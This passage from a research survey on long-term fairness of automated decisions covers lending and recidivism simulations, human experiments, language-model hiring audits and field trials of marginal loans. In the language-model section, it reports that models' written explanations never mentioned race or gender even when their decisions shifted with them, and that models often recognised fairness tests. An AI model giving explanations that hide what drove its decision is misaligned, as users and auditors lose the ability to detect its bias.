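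Groups can also differ in how their unqualified members score. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way and qualified people score the same in both, but unqualified people tend to score lower in group A than in group B. When the leg-up effect dominates and the bank gains enough from a good decision relative to what it loses on a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it, leaving group B behind. If the groups would have become equally qualified without any rule but have different score distributions, both rules make them unequally qualified. Zhang and colleagues think this natural equality is rare because it requires particular values of the probabilities.

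### Simulated borrowers and defendants

Zhang and colleagues then simulated repeated lending to Black and white Americans, starting from the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They took the initial repayment rates and the spread of scores from the data, but chose the transition probabilities themselves and always made the leg-up effect dominant.

Demographic parity generally brought the groups closer to equality than equal opportunity did. When both groups had the same transition probabilities, it led to roughly equal repayment rates for almost any value of those probabilities. Equal opportunity also produced equality if people who could repay usually kept that ability after a refusal. If they were likely to lose it, equal opportunity widened the gap as acceptance became more helpful to those who could not yet repay. When the researchers gave Black borrowers lower transition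 probabilities than white borrowers, the gap between the groups grew.

These results look very different from the active harm that Liu and colleagues found with the same scores. Liu and colleagues assumed that loans to risky borrowers hurt them, whereas Zhang and colleagues assumed that a loan makes even an unqualified borrower more likely to qualify later. The credit data contain no evidence for either assumption. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment, which supports their assumption for loans that come with that kind of help.

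They also ran simulations on records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In these simulations, a positive decision means jail, and the qualified share becomes the share who reoffend. They tried 125 sets of transition probabilities for each of four assumptions about the effects of jail, and compared the standard cut-off with a higher one, which jails fewer people, and a lower one, which jails more.

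| Assumed effect of jail on later reoffending | Jailing fewer reduced reoffending | Jailing more reduced reoffending | Never settled at the standard cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it for everyone | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Raises it for everyone | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Raises it for non-reoffenders, lowers it for reoffenders | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Lowers it for non-reoffenders, raises it for reoffenders | 79% | 63% | 6% |

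The first two columns of results cover only the runs that settled. In the others, reoffending kept rising and falling. When jail deters people, for instance, jailing many reduces reoffending, so the court jails fewer, and reoffending rises again. The simulations with COMPAS data didn't include a fairness rule, so they don't test compensation. They do show that a long-run average can poorly describe a system that never settles.

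### Changing the cut-offs or the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose three ways to do better than a standard fairness rule. One is to keep the rule but choose cut-offs that are less profitable in the short run. Lowering both groups' cut-offs raises the qualified share in both if the leg-up effect dominates, while raising them does so if lack of motivation dominates. The institution gives up some profit now but may recover it later from a better-qualified population.

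If the institution doesn't have to satisfy a fairness rule in every round, it can set a separate policy for each group and aim for equality in the long run. This works only if both groups can reach the same qualified share. In the leg-up example, a group ends up with 25% qualified if the bank rejects everyone and 75% if it accepts everyone, and every other policy leads to a share in between. Suppose group A follows this pattern, but in group B, 40% of rejected unqualified people become qualified and 90% of rejected qualified people stay so. Even if the bank rejected everyone in group B, 80% would be qualified, and no lending policy could raise group A above 75%.

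The third option is to change the transition probabilities, for example by training borrowers or helping rejected applicants to improve. Increasing any of a group's four probabilities always raises its qualified share in the long run. This is the safest of the three options because it doesn't require knowing which effect dominates, although somebody has to pay for the support. Coate and Loury similarly preferred rewarding workers to pushing employers to lower their standards.

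### Equal every year but unequal overall

Some lending models are too complicated to solve with equations, so researchers simulate them one applicant at a time. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google toolkit for doing this and some results from *Fairness Is Not Static*, by Alexander D'Amour, Srinivasan and others. The latter paper extends Liu and colleagues' lending problem from one round to many. The simulation determines at random whether each borrower repays, and people whose scores have risen or fallen may apply again. The bank sets its cut-offs using the loans it has already made.

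The researchers compared a bank that maximises profit with one that also satisfies equal opportunity at every step. The second bank reached the same share of would-be repayers in both groups each time, yet not over the simulation as a whole. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Repayers reached in A | Repayers reached in B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
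| Year 2 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Both years | 70 of 100 (70%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The bank was more generous in the second year, when most of group B's repayers applied. A regulator who checked annual figures would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who checked the total, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This doesn't mean that the bank treated anyone unfairly in either year. Gohar and colleagues describe a measure that avoids the problem by dividing the number of qualified applicants a lender accepted over time by the total number of qualified applicants. Annual figures matter more to someone refused a loan in the first year, who cares about the odds that year, while the total better reflects how much credit each group received.

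### Applicants who stop applying

The models described so far assume that people keep applying however often the bank refuses them. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues let applicants leave. They generated 5,000 artificial applicants, used 4,000 to train the bank's model and 1,000 to test it, and ran five rounds of lending. Each applicant knows ten others, eight from their own group and two from the other, and sees which of them the bank accepts.

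An applicant who is refused leaves if the bank also refused them the time before, even though they could repay. They also leave if, among the people they know, the bank has been rejecting a larger share of their own group than of the other group. Applicants who are refused because they would have defaulted leave too.

The researchers compared a bank that only maximises accuracy with three others. Two used demographic parity or equal opportunity. The third used a causal rule, long-term counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future date would be the same if they had belonged to the other group. These were the results:

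| | No rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in round 5 | 73.4% | 68.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Applicants still applying in round 5 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Difference between groups still applying, round 2 | 26.6 points | 9.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Difference between groups still applying, round 5 | 14.0 points | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
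| Long-term unfairness in round 5 (0 is best) | 0.244 | 0.610 | 0.329 | 0.053 |

Without a fairness rule, the disadvantaged group left much faster. The bank then looked fairer than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave, because the figures no longer included many of the people it had treated worst. Researchers call this survivorship bias, and it could also lead a real lender that monitors only its current applicants to overestimate its own fairness. Under demographic parity, the other group left faster.

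The long-term unfairness scores deserve less weight. They measure how far the groups' outcomes diverge as their features change over time. This measure and the causal rule come from the same earlier paper, so the causal rule's top score is unsurprising. The simulation also builds in a growing gap, because features improve each round by 0.2 in the disadvantaged group and 1.0 in the other, whatever the bank decides. Demographic parity may therefore have scored badly partly because it couldn't offset this built-in difference.

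The leaving rule is also drastic, since at least three quarters of applicants have left by the fifth round under every policy. Dankloff and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to try real data and other kinds of social networks. For now, the most useful finding is the survivorship bias, because it depends only on the assumption that people who feel badly treated are more likely to leave.

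### Gaps that return by chance

Hu and Chen's temporary rule can end once the groups are equal, provided that they then stay equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they will. Its model has two groups of the same size with no differences between them. Each person's type, high or low, represents how likely they are to succeed, and a college has places for a fraction *c* of the population. The college admits high types first and fills any remaining places with low types, admitting each type at the same rate in both groups.

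Anyone who attends the college becomes or remains a high type with probability *p*. A rejected high type remains one with a much lower probability, and a rejected low type stays low. The next generation starts with the resulting shares of high and low types. On average, the groups always end up equal, with a share *c* × *p* of high types in each, where *c* is the share of people the college has places for. If *c* is 30% and *p* is 90%, high types make up 27% of each group.

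However, chance keeps pushing the groups apart. A group that gets lucky in one generation wins more places, which gives it an advantage in the next. The effect is strongest when groups are small and places are scarce. With places for only 10% of people and about ten people in each group, nearly all the high types can come from one group at some point in 100 generations. With about 100 people in each group, the largest gap is still around half of what the number of places allows. Luck would hardly matter in a large university system, but Pokharel and colleagues suggest that it could matter among employees competing for promotion or applicants for a fellowship with few places.

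These accidental gaps eventually close, but this can take longer if college makes a big difference. By the paper's equations, the expected gap shrinks in each generation by at least half if *p* is 50%, and by at least a tenth if *p* is 90%.

Pokharel and colleagues then add an "affinity advantage". Rejected members of whichever group has more high types get an extra chance of success, for example because people help others from their own group find jobs. With this advantage, the gap never closes. If there are places for 30% of people and the success rate is 90%, an extra chance of three percentage points leads to about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. At 15 points or more, the trailing group eventually has no high types and gets no places.

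In a more realistic simulation, ability varied continuously and each group had 500 members. Without an affinity advantage, each group received about half the places over the long run. An average advantage of 0.06, compared with an initial standard deviation in ability of 1, gave the leading group about 60% of the places, and an advantage of at least 0.24 often gave it over 70%. Adding places reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

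The college never favours a group, so none of this tests compensation, but it does make a one-off correction look less likely to last. In Hu and Chen's model, the groups stay equal once their reputations match because nothing disturbs that equality. If luck can put one group ahead, and being ahead brings even a slight advantage, a government that drops the rule may have to bring it back, possibly to help the other group this time. This conclusion depends on the leading group getting the full advantage even when it leads by only one person. If a tiny lead brought only a tiny advantage, small gaps might have time to close.

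### How the field stands

Gohar and colleagues find that in most work on long-term fairness, researchers model one field, show that a policy becomes unfair with prolonged use, and propose a better one. Their survey compares 13 sets of methods, only five of which model how an institution's decisions change the people or conditions it faces later. Only two of the 13 are tied to a particular application, one to lending and the other to ranking and allocation. Many of the more flexible methods, including algorithms built to secure long-term fairness, need more data than most institutions could collect.

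The survey also lists unsolved problems. Researchers lack shared benchmarks for comparing methods over time, and they know little about how fairness in each round conflicts with fairness in the long run. Most models include only one characteristic, such as race or gender, although people belong to several groups at once. Researchers often can't get demographic data, which makes it hard to learn how real groups respond to decisions.

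The theorems show what a rule will do only under an assumption about how people respond to it. Zhang and colleagues show what happens if acceptance helps people qualify, and Coate and Loury show what happens if people stop training. Counting the models that end well or badly would reveal only which assumptions researchers prefer. To find out which response is more common, researchers need to follow real applicants after the decision, including those the institution rejected.

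## Experiments with people and with language models

In the models described so far, a fairness rule takes effect as soon as someone imposes it. In practice, an algorithm often only advises, and an employer or loan officer can ignore the advice. Researchers can measure that person's response in an experiment, whereas in a mathematical model they have to assume it. Experimenters randomly assign participants to see adjusted or ordinary advice, so any difference in choices beyond chance comes from the adjustment. Most experiments end once the choice is made, so they don't measure what happens to the applicant afterwards.

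### Employers who see an adjusted ranking

For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju recruited 1,079 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to play employers. Each participant filled three jobs: helping someone move house, staffing an event, and shopping. For each job, they saw a list of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and picked four in order of preference. Every list had seven men and three women, with invented names but real ratings and numbers of completed tasks.

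Some participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's own order, which put most of the women near the bottom, and others saw a random order. A third group saw an order produced by Det-Greedy, an algorithm that picks the highest-scoring candidate for each position while keeping men and women in fixed proportions throughout the list. Det-Greedy moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place.

| Women's share of choices | Moving | Event staffing | Shopping |
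|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, TaskRabbit order | 10.3% | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| First choice, random order | 22.0% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| First choice, adjusted order | 27.7% | 28.7% | 27.8% |
| All four choices, TaskRabbit order | 23.3% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| All four choices, adjusted order | 28.5% | 32.4% | 32.9% |

The adjustment helped women most in employers' first choices, so it mattered most when an employer needed only one person. Listing candidates in random order was enough to produce between half and two thirds of that gain, which suggests that much of the women's disadvantage came from their low position on the page.

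The effect also depended on the women's records. In one list, where five of the seven men but none of the women had completed more than 150 tasks, the adjustment raised women's share of all four choices for the moving job only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another list, hardly anyone had any experience, and the share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the remaining list, the women's records were slightly better than the men's. Employers already gave them 49.2% of the event-staffing places, and the adjustment lowered that share to 46.9%. Sühr and colleagues think that employers' own ideas of fairness explain this. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had deliberately balanced men and women, and the order of the list would not affect someone who had already decided to pick two of each.

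To test whether employers had preferences about gender itself, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, so that three men with the women's records competed against seven women. Under the adjusted ranking, employers gave the three men 30.9% of the places in the moving job, compared with 28.5% for the three women in the original version. For event staffing and shopping, the women did better than the men with identical records. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent preference. Their figures support a weaker claim, that employers' preferences left women with fewer moving jobs than they might have had but did not cancel the adjustment. Women's share rose most in the moving job, because it started lowest there, and the ranking's effect did not differ significantly between the original and swapped versions.

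These employers did not actually hire anyone, and everyone received the same 15-cent bonus. The researchers also picked lists with room for improvement and told participants that the ranking reflected, among other things, how likely each worker was to do the job well. An employer who knew that the algorithm had moved women up might have trusted it less.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they picked had done well. About a third had no advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" system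 that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both traits, which reduced its accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. Those who had advice were told what kind of system it came from.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, as Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The fair system only removed a preference and gave nobody extra help, so the experiment tested neutral advice. People might be more resistant to advice that openly compensates.

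People may follow advice more closely when they have no strong preference of their own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés from white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men with a simulated AI system. According to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), participants without advice chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With a racially biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to detect unconscious associations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

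*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automated matching. More deliberation was also associated with fairer lists. However, recruiters were not randomly assigned to a method, so they may have differed in other ways, such as the jobs they were filling.

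### What the public thinks of compensation

Institutions also have to consider whether people will accept a system that compensates. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 US residents. In one, an algorithm advised companies on whom to interview, and in the other it advised courts on whom to release on bail. Each participant read about one version of the algorithm:

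| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | Among similar people, it is more likely to recommend those from historically marginalised groups |
| Discriminatory | Among similar people, it is more likely to recommend those from historically privileged groups |
| Fair | It is equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group |
| Control | Nothing about how it treats groups |

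The descriptions did not name particular groups or use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

People rated the fair version highest in both experiments. In hiring, they rated the affirmative version between the fair and discriminatory ones on every measure, though they thought it less fair and less objective than an algorithm they knew nothing about. In bail decisions, they rated it no better than the discriminatory version. With the other experimental factors set aside, the version people read accounted for 14% to 24% of the variation in their ratings, which is a large effect for this kind of survey.

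Almost everyone agreed about the fair version, but participants disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair version, while conservatives rated it as low as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated the affirmative version higher than white participants did, and political views made no significant difference. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment. The political and racial differences accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation.

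Reading about past injustice had no detectable effect on participants' ratings. Lima and colleagues tested this by having some participants first read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had treated marginalised groups. They suggest that people disagree about compensation because they have different groups in mind. When asked who was marginalised, about 82% of participants named racial minorities, but only 23% named women (or, in some cases, men), and liberals were more likely to name most kinds of group. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not vary participants' beliefs about who is marginalised, so politics may have shaped both those beliefs and the ratings.

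The affirmative algorithm favours one group only among similar people, much as the example bank does under demographic parity. The experiments did not cover accepting someone less qualified, or adjusting a score that understates a group's ability. Someone who thinks adjustments should only correct errors could reject the affirmative algorithm and still accept adjusting such a score. The participants also came from an online panel and leaned slightly liberal.

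### Language models that lean without being asked

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can favour a group without being told to, whereas a bank that lowers a cut-off knows it has done so. For example, an employer can ask a model in a written request, or prompt, whether to interview someone. If the answer changes with the applicant's name, the model is biased. A bias in favour of a disadvantaged group looks like compensation, but it is possible that nobody intended it or chose its size.

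Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found such a lean in an early test. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 hypothetical decisions, from granting a loan to issuing a visa, and varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 questions. They put these to Claude 2.0, then Anthropic's current model, and compared its probability *p* of answering yes with its probability *p*₀ for a white man of 60:

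score = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

A score of 1 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. Women, non-binary people and all non-white groups had positive scores, while older people had negative ones. When the prompt gave a name instead of stating race and gender, the effect was much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers could only guess at the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or the model may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the law forbade the model to consider protected characteristics removed most of the effect. The average score fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%, and the answers stayed close to the originals.

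Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing models to avoid bias was a fragile remedy. They gave models real résumés from IT workers under different names, always with such an instruction. With a bare prompt, the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, the gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. In one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

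Small changes in the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. When the prompt included a description of Meta, the owner of Facebook, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. The lean persisted when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language was not the only cause.

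None of the models' explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer could not have found the bias by reading them. This was true even for 63 résumés on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

Karvonen and Marks did find a way to remove it from models whose internal workings they could edit. As a model reads, it represents the text as lists of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for, say, Black and white people, and found the direction *u* in which they differed. They then changed each list *v* to

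*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then sits halfway between the groups on that trait, whatever the résumé says. The gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college with mostly Black students, which would defeat an employer who just deleted names. Its cost was a drop in general knowledge scores of under half a point in two models, and 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others.

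### Which way newer models lean

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on a larger scale. For each model they used about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. A similar test varied gender. The prompt asked the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. These are some of the results:

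| Model | Released | Race favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | White, by 2.1 points | Men, by 1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | Women, by 5.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | Black, by 3.0 points | Women, by 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Black, by 0.6 points | Women, by 1.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | Black, by 1.0 points | Women, by 2.1 points |
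| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Black, by 1.6 points | Women, by 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white or male names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, and suggest that developers' training methods first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. But they tested only one model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, also released that year, already tended to favour women and non-white people on Anthropic's questions. The reversal may therefore be partly a difference between companies or tests.

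Newer models treat racial and gender groups even more alike. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Applicants with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and their shortlisting rate differed from white applicants' by 0.2 percentage points.

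In simple yes-or-no hiring decisions, models released since 2024 have either slightly favoured Black and female candidates or favoured no group. This may not hold for a particular employer. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked neutral until the prompt became more realistic.

### Why the studies disagree

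Some studies have found the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, report that Black men fared worst in a simulation of résumé screening. According to the University of Washington, the three models tested favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. However, these models searched for the résumés that best matched a job description and were not asked for a decision, so whatever makes chatbots favour minorities may not affect them.

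Bias can vary with the task even within one kind of model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, JobFair, in which seven of ten models scored men lower in at least one industry. The paper suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job advertisement.

The design of a test can also hide or create a difference. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models always ranked them equally, and usually recognised a fairness test when asked what the request was for. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were concealing a preference, but such a test cannot reveal one either. The researchers therefore hid the names among applications of varying quality, and the models identified this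 as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference they measured. Researchers who did not vary the order could mistake this effect for demographic bias.

### Why a lean is not a benefit

A model can favour a group in one decision and disfavour it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them. But the models also recommended paying the women less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar a man would get.

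In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller pay gap in five mostly older models. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. Every model's salary estimates were higher for the male versions, by an average of 1% to 2.8%. One of these models was GPT-4o-mini, which had slightly favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test. Part of the gap came from wording, because the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and the male versions used ones such as "decisive". When both versions used the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

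It is also unclear whether a lean in hiring corrects mismeasurement or just gives a preference, because the candidates in these experiments are invented and have no later job performance to check.

A yes is also not always good for the person who gets it. Tamkin and colleagues counted yes as the favourable answer in all 70 of their decisions, including those about loans, but Liu and colleagues showed with a model that a loan can leave a risky borrower worse off.

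## Field studies of lending, hiring and admissions

A lender can measure how a loan affects risky borrowers by approving a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse and later comparing them with those it refused. Several lenders have run such trials with researchers, usually to learn whether their rules were too strict. Compensatory models also approve applicants who fall just short of the cut-off, so these trials test the assumption that lending to them does harm.

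### Loans to people a lender would have refused

For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made four-month loans to the working poor at an annual rate of 200%. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand owed four monthly payments of 367.50 rand. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches refused about 1,500 first-time applicants and marked 787 of them as marginal. Software then randomly selected 325 of the 787 for the officers to approve. The officers complied only 53% of the time, because bad loans could reduce their branch's pay. Interviewers who knew nothing about the trial surveyed the applicants' households six to twelve months later.

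| Outcome | Applicants the software picked, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Working at the time of the survey | 11 percentage points more |
| Household went hungry in the past month | 5.8 points fewer |
| Household above the poverty line | 7.4 points more |
| Earnings | Higher by about 16% of the median income |
| Stress | 8% higher |
| Has a credit score one year later | 7.6 points more |
| Credit score, among people who have one | No detectable change after one or two years |

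The results for poverty and earnings fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the result for stress falls further short. Only about half of the people the software picked received a loan, so the effect on borrowers was roughly twice as large. Everyone had a job when they applied, and the loans seem to have helped borrowers keep their jobs, for example by paying for transport to work.

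The reported effects of the loans on mental health differ. Karlan and Zinman found that it got worse among women but not men, whereas J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports more stress but less depression among men, and no significant effect on women.

The credit scores are most relevant to Liu and colleagues' model, which assumed that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and a repaid loan raises it by 75. In the trial, 71.5% of marginal borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those the company approved normally. At the marginal borrowers' repayment rate, the model's formula gives an expected change of 225 × 0.715 − 150, or a gain of about 11 points. The trial could easily have missed such a small change. The model would not have predicted harm for these borrowers, so the good results do not refute it. They do suggest that this lender's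 rules were too strict, as its managers had suspected, and the marginal loans earned an estimated profit of $32 each. But by the same formula, harm begins once the chance of repaying falls below two thirds, less than five percentage points below the rate in the trial, so the lender may not have had much room to relax its rules further.

The South African results may overstate how well an automated system would do, because a bank that simply lowers a cut-off has no loan officers screening applicants. In the study, loan officers had already removed the applicants they considered hopeless, and they then rejected nearly half of the people the software picked.

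In a second trial, in Manila, software made the choice itself. In *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, Karlan and Zinman describe a bank that scored small business owners from 0 to 100. It approved those above 59 and refused those below 31. In between, the software approved people at random, with a 60% or 85% chance depending on their score. The 1,601 people in this range were most of the applicants, so many of them were less marginal than those in the South African trial. Staff could still turn someone down after checking the application.

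One to two years later, households in the approved group owned slightly fewer businesses and had about 0.27 fewer paid employees than those in the refused group, which averaged 0.88. Their well-being was slightly lower, but they were better able to cope with risk. The bank wrote off only 7.4% of the loans, so this trial also provides little evidence about borrowers who are likely to default.

### When an algorithm's rejections get loans

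Lenders in poorer countries make small loans through mobile phones, using machine learning to score people with no credit history. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, studied a Kenyan lender that approved a random selection of the people its model had rejected. The loans were about $40, according to Devex, and annual interest on such loans is typically above 100%. Borrowers later reported 20.8% higher monthly income than similar people who did not get loans, and were 23.5% more likely to have work.

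This study comes close to testing what happens when a bank lowers an automated cut-off. Its serious weakness is that the lender learned about someone's later income only if they applied for another loan. Borrowers who defaulted and never came back are missing from the income data, much like the applicants who left in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation. The researchers compared people with similar credit scores who had applied at similar times, and they found similar effects on spending and travel in data that the lender's app collected automatically. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people could delete the app. The estimated income gain may well be too high.

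A Nigerian trial went further and approved half of the new applicants automatically, whatever their score, while the other half had to meet the usual cut-off (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*). Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) report in *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* that approval made people whom the lender would otherwise have refused feel substantially better off after three months. Larger loans had no further effect. Chen and colleagues note that this trial and similar studies found little change in income, spending or savings, so their own result is unusual.

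In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022) also found no harm to borrowers' finances overall, although most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees.

### Evidence of harm from British payday loans

Payday loans in Britain turned out much worse. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) followed about 735,000 people who first applied for one in 2012 or 2013, across nearly the whole market. The loans averaged £260 for 17 days and at the time cost around 500% a year. Lenders usually decided automatically, using a score and a cut-off that applicants did not know. The study compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who are almost the same, so if their finances later diverge, the loan is the likely cause.

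Getting a payday loan made borrowers no more likely to miss payments on their other debts in the first six months, but raised that likelihood by 31 percentage points over the next six. It also made them more likely to exceed their overdraft limit and lowered their credit score by about 26 points. One reason is that the first loan led to more borrowing. Recipients soon held about 50% more credit products of other kinds, such as personal loans and credit cards. The main Nigerian result covers only three months, which would have been too short to detect this harm.

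These were automated decisions about marginal applicants, so the result is more directly relevant than the South African one. But it applies to expensive loans, whose price Britain has capped since 2015.

Another British study casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a credit score falls only after a default. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, studied a lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan officers at random. Some officers approved more people than others, so luck partly determined who got a loan. Taking one cut the average borrower's score by 4.7% within the same quarter, before they had any trouble repaying. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2023), adds that borrowers later got less credit from banks even though they repaid their debts no worse.

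Applicants near this lender's cut-off already had poor scores, and a loan did not lower them further, which conflicts with the 26-point fall. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the other study covered only one lender, which had about 2.3% of the market and made longer loans than usual. They add that the study had no data on whether applicants the lender refused had borrowed elsewhere.

Marginal loans helped borrowers in South Africa but hurt them in Britain. The British loans cost more, but price may not fully explain the difference. Many British borrowers already had other debts to fall behind on. In Kenya, there was some evidence that loans helped most when people borrowed for a business, or when they had no credit bureau score and so had little access to other credit. Loans may therefore do more good where credit is scarce, but this is a guess, because no study varied price and scarcity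 separately.

### How hiding a variable can hurt the group it should help

A government can stop lenders from seeing information that counts against disadvantaged people, instead of lowering a cut-off. The lender then has to guess at the missing information, and its guess may be worse for some people than the truth would have been.

Suppose that a bank lends to anyone with more than a 70% chance of repaying. People without a past default have an 85% chance, and people with one have a 40% chance. The bank can see which group each applicant belongs to, or infer it from something like their address. These invented numbers show what happens if the government deletes the records of past defaults:

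| | No past default | Past default | Average chance of repaying | Loans before | Loans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 67% | 60 | 0 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 76% | 80 | 100 |

In group A, 60 reliable borrowers lose their loans and nobody gains. Only the 20 people in group B with a past default benefit. If the bank could not tell the groups apart, the average chance of repayment would be 71.5% and everyone would get a loan. So the harm depends on the bank being able to use group membership in place of the information it lost.

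Chile tried such a policy, deleting records of past defaults from the credit files that lenders use. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, worked out how the deletion changed each person's predicted risk and then compared what people borrowed before and after. Those who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. The second group was larger, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. (An earlier version of the study had put the fall at 9%.)

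Among poorer people with short credit histories, defaulters gained most and people who had never defaulted lost most. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that limits on information often hurt the people they are meant to help. That is only partly true of Chile, because many defaulters, presumably the people the policy was meant to help, did benefit.

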